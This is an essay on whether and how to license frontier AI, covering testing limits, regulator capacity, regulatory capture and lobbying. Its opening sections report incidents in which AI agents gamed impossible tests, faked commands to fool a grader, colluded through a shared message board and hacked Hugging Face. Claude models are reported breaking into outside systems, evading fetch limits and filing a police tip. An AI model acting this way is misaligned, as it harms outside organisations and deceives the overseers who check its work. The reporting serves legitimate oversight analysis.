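In early July 2026 OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. It later let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, study what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack that grew out of cheating on the test. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for another way to pass and discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared system for installing software.

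About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their written reasoning shows they expected the grading program to check how they had obtained each answer. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that program worked. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Others uploaded malicious datasets, and eventually the agents ran their own code on the company's servers.

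About 95 percent of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so nobody would have submitted it for release approval. The other 5 percent ran on a version of GPT-5.6. On July 8, the day the agents set up their main message board, Axios reported that the administration had approved that model's broad launch. OpenAI had turned off the public version's hacking filters for the test, and the investigators think those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. So the government may have been right to approve the product, even though agents running on the same model without its filters joined an attack three days later.

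A license that covered training and internal use would have had a better chance. OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, so an inspector who could read the training logs would have had about two months to notice.

Anthropic's models also did harm during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was online because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic defended early testing by saying that a developer has to find out a new model's abilities before releasing it, according to PBS News'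 *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. That is a good reason to test before release, and also a reason to regulate the testing.

The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) were milder. Claude models ran commands on other people's servers through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on paid data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

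Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 used an online tip form to tell the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and perform tasks on random web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but did not mention forms. A review limited to the most capable models would have missed Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had been selling since October 2025, and a test of hacking skill would not have covered false police tips. A duty to monitor internal use and report incidents quickly fits this case better, since Anthropic took more than two months to disclose it. The government's response also concerned the companies' practices rather than their models. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government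 websites* (2026), the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems.

Deliberate misuse mostly happens after a model's release, so requiring approval before release could in principle prevent it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes people who abused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic sees more danger in AI letting attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer people at every stage than in AI inventing new attacks on a large scale. If Anthropic is right, regulators who screen models for exceptional hacking ability would approve many that criminals find useful.

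### What tests can find

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July, after the US government lifted its export controls on the model. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards.

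Testers can easily find something a model does in one run out of five, since ten runs have about a 90 percent chance of revealing it. Rare behavior is much harder to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times daily.

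Testers also have to know what to look for. Anthropic has published case studies in which models altered records, hid changes to code or mislabeled transcripts, so that other evaluators can measure similar failures. But OpenAI's agents cooperated only when thousands of them ran at once and shared a system. A tester who examined one agent at a time would have missed this, even with the right model.

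The records themselves may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes they found were small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the grading program, not people. But the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so GPT-5.6 did most of the reading. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

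Anthropic had trouble searching its own records. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found the break-in only in August, then searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other cases as serious. A government reviewer would have less access and much less time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of a single incident could take weeks or months. The government's review of a new model lasts at most 30 days.

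All of these break-ins began in tests, so a law that required more testing would also need rules for containing the tests. Anthropic has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, and the British institute no longer provides it by default. Both changes make testing safer but less like the conditions in which customers use the models.

Tests are better at showing what a model can do than what it will do. A regulator could reasonably rely on them to find out whether a model can write working attacks on software, but they are much weaker evidence that the model won't attack anyone.

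### The regulator's staff and independence

The main federal office for testing commercial AI models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The National Security Agency, which runs the classified hacking test, is far larger, but it works in secret and AI is a small part of its job.

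Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's budget at $11 million and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it includes part of a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the center needs $26 million a year. Representative Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte in January that the center could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

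The METR investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days to study one incident. OpenAI supplied the computing free, but paying for it would have taken almost 4 percent of CAISI's yearly budget.

Low pay also makes hiring hard. Federal salaries stop at around $250,000, which America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls a fraction of what private companies pay even average AI specialists. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. In November CAISI was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

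The center's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Closer supervision may well make the government faster, but it also makes it easier for a company to go over the testers' heads or for a president to punish a company. Congress tried to prevent this in 1938 by letting the president dismiss airline regulators only for cause.

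CAISI also relies on companies for some of its tests. In October Scale AI published a test of AI's risks in chemistry, its first through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. The test may be excellent, but a regulator that can't build its own tests has to trust that it is.

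The government has the power to refuse, and in June it forced two models off the market with one letter. But it lacks the people to decide well when to use that power. The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to a new under secretary without authorizing any money for it, though the June draft had set aside $100 million a year. Still, a regulator of frontier AI would supervise only a handful of companies, while Britain's first four factory inspectors had 4,000 mills. A few dozen experts with good access might be enough.

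### Models outside the system

An American license does not bind Chinese developers, and several of them let anyone download their models. In September 2025, CAISI, which then still published its findings, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed the best American ones and had much weaker safeguards. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

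Chinese models have improved a great deal since then. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, scored 81 percent on a hacking test on which the company's previous model had scored 33 percent. Moonshot had lowered the new model's score from 90.5 percent by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The company published the model's parameters in November, so anyone with enough computing power can try to teach it what Moonshot left out.

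Open models still trail the best American ones by some months, and licensing protects the public most during that gap. Suppose an American lab builds a model that can find serious flaws in banking software, and a downloadable model will be able to do the same eight months later. Blocking the lab's release keeps the tool from criminals for those eight months. If the banks can use the model in the meantime to find and repair the flaws, they will be much safer when the open one arrives. Otherwise, blocking the release only postpones the attacks. This is the best argument for the "trusted partners" in the June order.

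Open models matter less for accidents than for misuse. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. The availability of Chinese models did not cause the attack, and preventing it would still have been worthwhile. Foreign competition therefore weakens the case for licensing to prevent misuse more than the case for supervising what labs do internally.

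### The argument for licensing

Supporters of licensing argue that some harms are too large and too permanent to deal with afterward. The 2026 incidents help their case because they show labs losing control of their own models. Hugging Face says it cut off the attackers on July 13, but the agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems over the following days. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it may be the last. If the next failure could do irreparable damage, someone outside the lab has to be able to prevent it.

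One reply is that this supports outside control of what happens inside a lab, which release approval does not provide. Another is that a weak regulator can make things worse, because a company whose model has passed an official review will point to the approval when something goes wrong, and customers may take fewer precautions. Supporters can answer that Congress and the White House chose to make CAISI weak and could strengthen it for much less than the labs spend on a single model.

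### The argument against licensing

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent skeptics. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that nobody can certify a model as safe, because the danger depends on how people use it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will attach a brochure or a virus. They conclude that defenses belong outside the model, in email filters and secure software.

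Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), rejects licensing, along with other attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost of any given capability keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. If enforcement worked, everyone would depend on a few models, and a flaw in one would affect everyone at once. They prefer resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage whichever model causes it, and they support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to adapt.

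Moonshot's hacking scores support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that capabilities would spread. The Hugging Face attack is harder for them to explain. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers during a test, so businesses' slow adoption of AI gave the company no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the agents got in through ordinary weaknesses: exposed credentials and a software system that did not keep its users apart. Better security at both companies might have stopped them. But resilience depends on thousands of organizations repairing their systems before attackers reach them, and a delay in frontier AI can give those organizations time to do it.

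### Four ways to design the check

A government could require approval of each release, license companies, place inspectors inside them, or make them pay for the harm they cause.

| Design | Harm before release | Detection | What the government needs | Open and foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release approval | Not covered | Limited to what a short test can show | Expert testers who can work fast | Covered only if the law reaches whoever distributes them |
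| Company license | Covered | Judges security and practices, not each model | Fewer decisions, but a willingness to shut down a large firm | Mostly not covered |
| Embedded inspectors | Covered | Best access to training and internal use | A small number of highly skilled people | Not covered |
| Liability | Covered | Relies on victims finding out | Courts | Covered in theory, but hard to collect |

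A company license can set rules for how a lab contains its tests, which release approval does not cover. But revoking the license of a company with hundreds of millions of customers would hurt so many people that a regulator would hesitate to do it, and the company would know that. Smaller penalties, such as suspending one risky kind of test, would be more believable threats.

Embedded inspectors come closest to meeting the timing and detection conditions, and the METR investigation shows what they would need. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data each time, which greatly improved their findings. But OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model, which the company had shut down. Their remit did not include judging the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. They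 admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting decisions.

An inspector with a legal right of entry, like those Parliament appointed in 1833, can return without an invitation. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* proposed that the law require investigations of incidents above a certain severity, with the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. That would solve the access problem, but only after an accident, while inspectors who are there all year could also prevent one.

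Liability, which David Sacks favored, needs no regulator and applies wherever the harm occurs. It works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a lab has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and could pay at most $50 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the lab's expected payment is only $500 million. The lab would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though it would prevent $10 billion in expected damage to everyone else. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could cover losses that large. For smaller harms, such as the break-ins of 2026, liability gives labs a good reason to be careful.

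None of these designs does much about a model that a Chinese company publishes and a criminal downloads. The measures that would help are those Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as repairing software and securing credentials. A license can at most give people more time to carry them out.

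## Would licensing entrench the leading AI labs?

A license that made AI safer could still leave customers with fewer companies to choose from. Speaking about Anthropic, James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle (2026), "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Some members of Congress suspect the same thing.

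### Five ways it could happen

The simplest way licensing could entrench the leading labs is through its fixed cost, which closed the workshops in the lamp example. How much that cost matters depends on how large it is compared with a lab's other costs.

Waiting for a license can cost a lab more than the paperwork. Suppose the government can review two models at a time, each review takes 30 days, and five labs apply on the same day. The first two labs get their answers after 30 days and the fifth after 90. A leading lab can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a start-up whose only product is under review has nothing to sell. If that start-up is fifth in line and spends $20 million a month on staff and computing, it will spend $60 million before it earns anything.

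Official discretion is a third way licensing could entrench the leading labs. The federal testing center, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and had renegotiated an earlier one with Anthropic. A newcomer would have no such relationship. But officials can also use their discretion against a leading lab. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and a federal judge called the move "Orwellian".

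The leading labs can also influence the standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's safety framework would have to draw on "widely-accepted" industry practices as well as government ones, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The leaders largely determine those industry practices, and a lab that already follows them pays little to comply. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to set safety standards together, and none of them was a small developer. Evaluators who learned their work at the leading labs, or on those labs' models, may also be slow to accept a newcomer's different methods. Supporters can fairly reply that the leaders have the most experience with dangerous models, so a standard that ignored their practices would probably be worse.

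The last way licensing could entrench the leading labs is by limiting open-weight models. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would prohibit developers from releasing a covered model, even as open source, unless they complied with the government's testing program. Biometric Update reports a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A license could also exclude open models without mentioning them, by requiring developers to log every user or withdraw a faulty model, which the maker of a downloadable model could not do.

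Restricting open models could be worth more to the leading labs than any paperwork requirement. In the lamp example, foreign makers who sold at $100.50 kept the factory from raising its price. Open models limit the price of closed models in the same way, because few customers will pay much more for a closed model than it costs to run an open one of similar quality. The White House's 2026 framework reportedly exempts open models, so it leaves this limit in place.

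### What compliance would cost three companies

The best official estimate of compliance time is for a rule much milder than a license. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring any company that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or that owned a very large computing cluster, to report to it every quarter. The department would then ask about security, ownership of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. It estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on this, and that between zero and 15 companies were large enough to be covered. The proposal was based on the Biden order that Trump later revoked.

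*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides the 5,000 hours among 15 companies, which comes to 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California cost study that Rinehart also examines, each company would spend about $33,500 a year. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours, or about $100,000.

Trade groups told the department that its estimate was much too low. The chief executive of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. For New York's RAISE Act, AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic* reports 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, which would cost $108,000 to $283,000 at the same wage. The estimate of hours came from asking language models to read the bill, so it is a rough check at best.

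A license would cost more than any of these reports, because the lab would also have to pay for testing and security. The table below assumes an invented license cost of $20 million a year, and the challenger and the start-up are also invented. The leading lab's revenue is based on Anthropic's, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts at $17 billion for the quarter, or $68 billion a year. The leading lab's training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the range that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives for this year's frontier models.

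| | Leading lab | Challenger | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $68 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Largest training run | $500 million | $200 million | $5 million |
| Official estimate ($33,500) as a share of that run | 0.007% | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| Highest outside estimate ($815,500) as a share of that run | 0.2% | 0.4% | 16% |
| License ($20 million) as a share of that run | 4% | 10% | 400% |
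| License ($20 million) as a share of revenue | 0.03% | 2% | 200% |

Reporting would burden the start-up if the highest estimate is right, but would hardly affect the challenger. The license would put the start-up out of business and cost the challenger a noticeable part of its budget.

With a size threshold, the start-up would pay nothing. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training a model with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, 20 times the cost of the start-up's largest run. The challenger exceeds both that threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, so it would still pay 2 percent of its revenue while the leader paid 0.03 percent. Under the FRONTIER Act's top tier, only the leader would pay.

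A threshold set just below the challenger therefore protects the leader most, since start-ups with $10 million in revenue will not soon take its customers. The leader would gain if it won enough business from the challenger to cover its own $20 million cost. At a profit margin of 20 percent, it would need $100 million in new sales, a tenth of the challenger's revenue.

The choice of measure matters as well as the level. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* points out that this would have included labs with large training runs and no revenue, while a $500 million revenue threshold leaves them out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that under rules based on company size, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could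 count as small by number of employees, while a huge company in another industry could be covered because it was trying out AI.

### Who has borne the restrictions so far

The June 2026 restrictions applied to two of the leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, while companies with weaker models could keep selling. A regulator that concentrates on the most capable models will tend to handicap whoever is ahead.

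But the leaders could also withstand it. Anthropic's revenue grew in the following quarter, though more slowly than before. A company with only one model might not have survived 18 days of export controls like those imposed on Anthropic, so such controls could become a barrier if the government applied them to challengers too.

### Which companies paid for which side

If licensing would mainly protect the leading labs, those labs should be campaigning for it and their trailing competitors should be fighting it. Federal lobbying totals are weak evidence on this, because they also cover chips, data centers and much else. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying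 as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's lobbying subjects.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that lobbying spending jumped in the third quarter, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and possible stricter rules. That timing is consistent with companies trying to limit the damage.

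Election spending shows more clearly what each company wants. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *Here's what's in the RAISE Act*. The super PAC set out to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation.

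The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Bores, who ran for Congress and lost in June. Earle attributes about $10 million of the support for him to Anthropic-affiliated groups, so the two sides probably spent similar amounts on his race.

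| Company | What a strict federal license would probably do to it | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help it, if officials treated it fairly | Funded Public First Action; asked for federal testing with power to block models |
| OpenAI | Help it | Asked for licenses in 2023 and opposed them in 2025; its president funds Leading the Future |
| Google | Help it | Agreed to federal testing; kept its lobbying at about the usual level |
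| Meta | Uncertain, since it could afford a license but might have to stop releasing open models | Set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials |
| xAI | Uncertain, since it is a newer lab with a very rich owner | Agreed to federal testing; its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's call to slow down |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Hurt the start-ups it invests in | Funds Leading the Future |

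The Meta figure comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that Musk also gave $250 million to groups that supported Trump before the 2024 election, but he had many possible reasons for doing so.

Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz behave as the theory predicts. The main difficulty for the theory is OpenAI, which is at the frontier and would gain as much as Anthropic from a barrier to entry, yet its president pays for a campaign against much milder rules than a license. He may think regulation would cost OpenAI more than protection from rivals would be worth, or that OpenAI doesn't need the protection. Google hasn't fought publicly for a barrier either.

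Anthropic's support for regulation may be sincere, self-interested, or both. Bores's law imposes duties on Anthropic itself, and the company has delayed its own training run. But it also drafted a bill that would have been easier on frontier labs than the FRONTIER Act.

The known sums on the other side are larger, with more than $100 million for Leading the Future and $65 million from Meta, compared with Anthropic's $40 million. If money has distorted AI policy, it has more likely weakened or prevented rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The money has not reliably won elections. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost.

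Critics who call the congressional bills a gift to the industry often have something other than licensing in mind. The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions denounced the June discussion draft as a "giveaway to the AI industry" because it would block state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The trade association NetChoice opposed the audits, warning that they could expose developers' trade secrets. It would have had little reason to oppose them if they favored the industry.

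### Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, provides the most useful recent evidence of how a law with heavy compliance duties affects a technology market. It covers nearly every organization that handles Europeans' personal data.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the main studies. Frey and Presidente found that the law reduced technology companies' profits by 2.1 percent. Demirer and colleagues found that companies stored 26 percent less data, but their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Costs rose so little because data is a small part of most companies' costs. If data makes up 2 percent of a company's costs and becomes 20 percent more expensive, total costs rise by 0.4 percent.

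According to the review, the most reliable finding is that small companies bore most of the costs, while large companies benefited as the market became more concentrated. This supports the fixed-cost argument even though the average cost was low.

The comparison with AI licensing is weak in two ways. The GDPR's duties reach companies of all sizes, including shops and small websites, whereas most of the AI proposals would reach only companies that can pay for very large training runs. The review recommends tiers that reserve the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as India's data protection law does. The GDPR also lets a company start selling without permission, so the European studies can't show the effect of checking each new product before it is sold, and in this respect they may understate the effect of a license.

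### What studies of capture have measured

Birhane and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to document capture in AI policy. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025.

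Their results depend heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum and 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Two people independently labeled each of the 100 articles. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement until they agreed on an answer or dropped the label, so the final count is more careful but does not reflect independent judgments.

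Birhane and colleagues use the word capture more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. They count breaking copyright or privacy law as capture, along with downplaying a product's risks. These acts may harm the public, but they don't show that an industry changed a policy. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

These findings weigh against the fear that labs are using safety rules against competitors. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape, and both are arguments for fewer rules. But the articles end before the reviews and bills of 2026, so they could not include a case of a lab using a licensing bill to keep out rivals.

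The other prominent study, *AI safety and regulatory capture*, appeared in the journal AI & Society in August 2025. According to the abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, it argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, describes the harms that captured rules would probably cause, and criticizes several proposed remedies. It warns about what could happen and describes no measurement. Neither study compared the number of new AI companies, their market shares or their prices with and without a rule, which a test of entrenchment would require.

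### Does the cost of computing already keep rivals out?

Supporters of licensing argue that a license requirement would exclude almost nobody who could otherwise compete, because very few companies can afford to build a frontier model.

A $20 million license is tiny compared with what frontier developers already spend. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion a model by late 2027. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and lost $23.3 billion in a single quarter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counted fewer than ten developers worldwide with models trained with more than 1.5 × 10^25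 operations in early 2025.

But the effect of a license depends on the few companies that could raise the money to enter. If four labs compete and the license deters a fifth, customers have one fewer lab to choose from, even though the license makes no difference to the thousands of companies that were never going to enter. The challenger in the table is a company like that fifth lab.

Computing also gets cheaper. If the cost of 10^26 operations halves every two years, a run that cost $100 million in 2025 would cost $25 million in 2029, and an unchanged threshold would by then cover companies that Congress had meant to exempt. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds under the FRONTIER Act, but they wouldn't rise automatically.

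The reply is weakest for companies that don't compete at the frontier. Many of them adapt open models that someone else paid to train, so a license that blocked open releases would keep them out even though the cost of a frontier run doesn't.

### The comparison with the airline board

Conservatives and liberals both warn about entrenchment. Bolt (2026) makes the conservative case in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*. Noah (2026), a liberal, wants regulation but warns in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. The strongest precedent for fears of a protected monopoly is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which refused every company that applied for a trunk certificate after 1950.

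The resemblance is mainly political. Both the airlines and Amodei asked Washington to help restrain competition. The labs' plan to coordinate their pace, which critics call a cartel, resembles the airlines' agreements to offer fewer seats, which the Board approved.

The Civil Aeronautics Board could refuse a competent airline because there were enough airlines already, and it could set fares. None of the main AI proposals would give a regulator those powers over labs and the prices of their models. The proposals are closer to the aircraft certificate of 1926, which did not stop a boom in new designs.

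After the Second World War, a few pilots with a surplus plane could afford to start an airline, so the certificate they needed from the Civil Aeronautics Board was the main barrier. Starting a frontier AI lab takes billions of dollars, which already limits entry. An AI license would add another barrier, but it would probably make less difference than the airline certificate did.

Critics still have reason to worry that a safety license could turn into an economic one. The FRONTIER Act would have auditors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a newcomer's model would give its customers $5 billion in benefits and has a 0.02 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected cost of $200 million. The model easily passes if the auditor counts the full $5 billion. But if customers could get nearly the same benefits from models already on sale,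 the auditor might count only what the new model adds, say $100 million, which is less than the expected cost.

Under the second method, the auditor would in effect ask whether the public needs another seller, as the Board did. The leading labs' models would have passed when there were fewer models to compare them with. The 1938 act did not tell the Board to protect existing airlines from newcomers, but the Board came to do so. Congress could keep auditors from doing the same for the leading labs by barring them from counting the availability of similar models against a new one.
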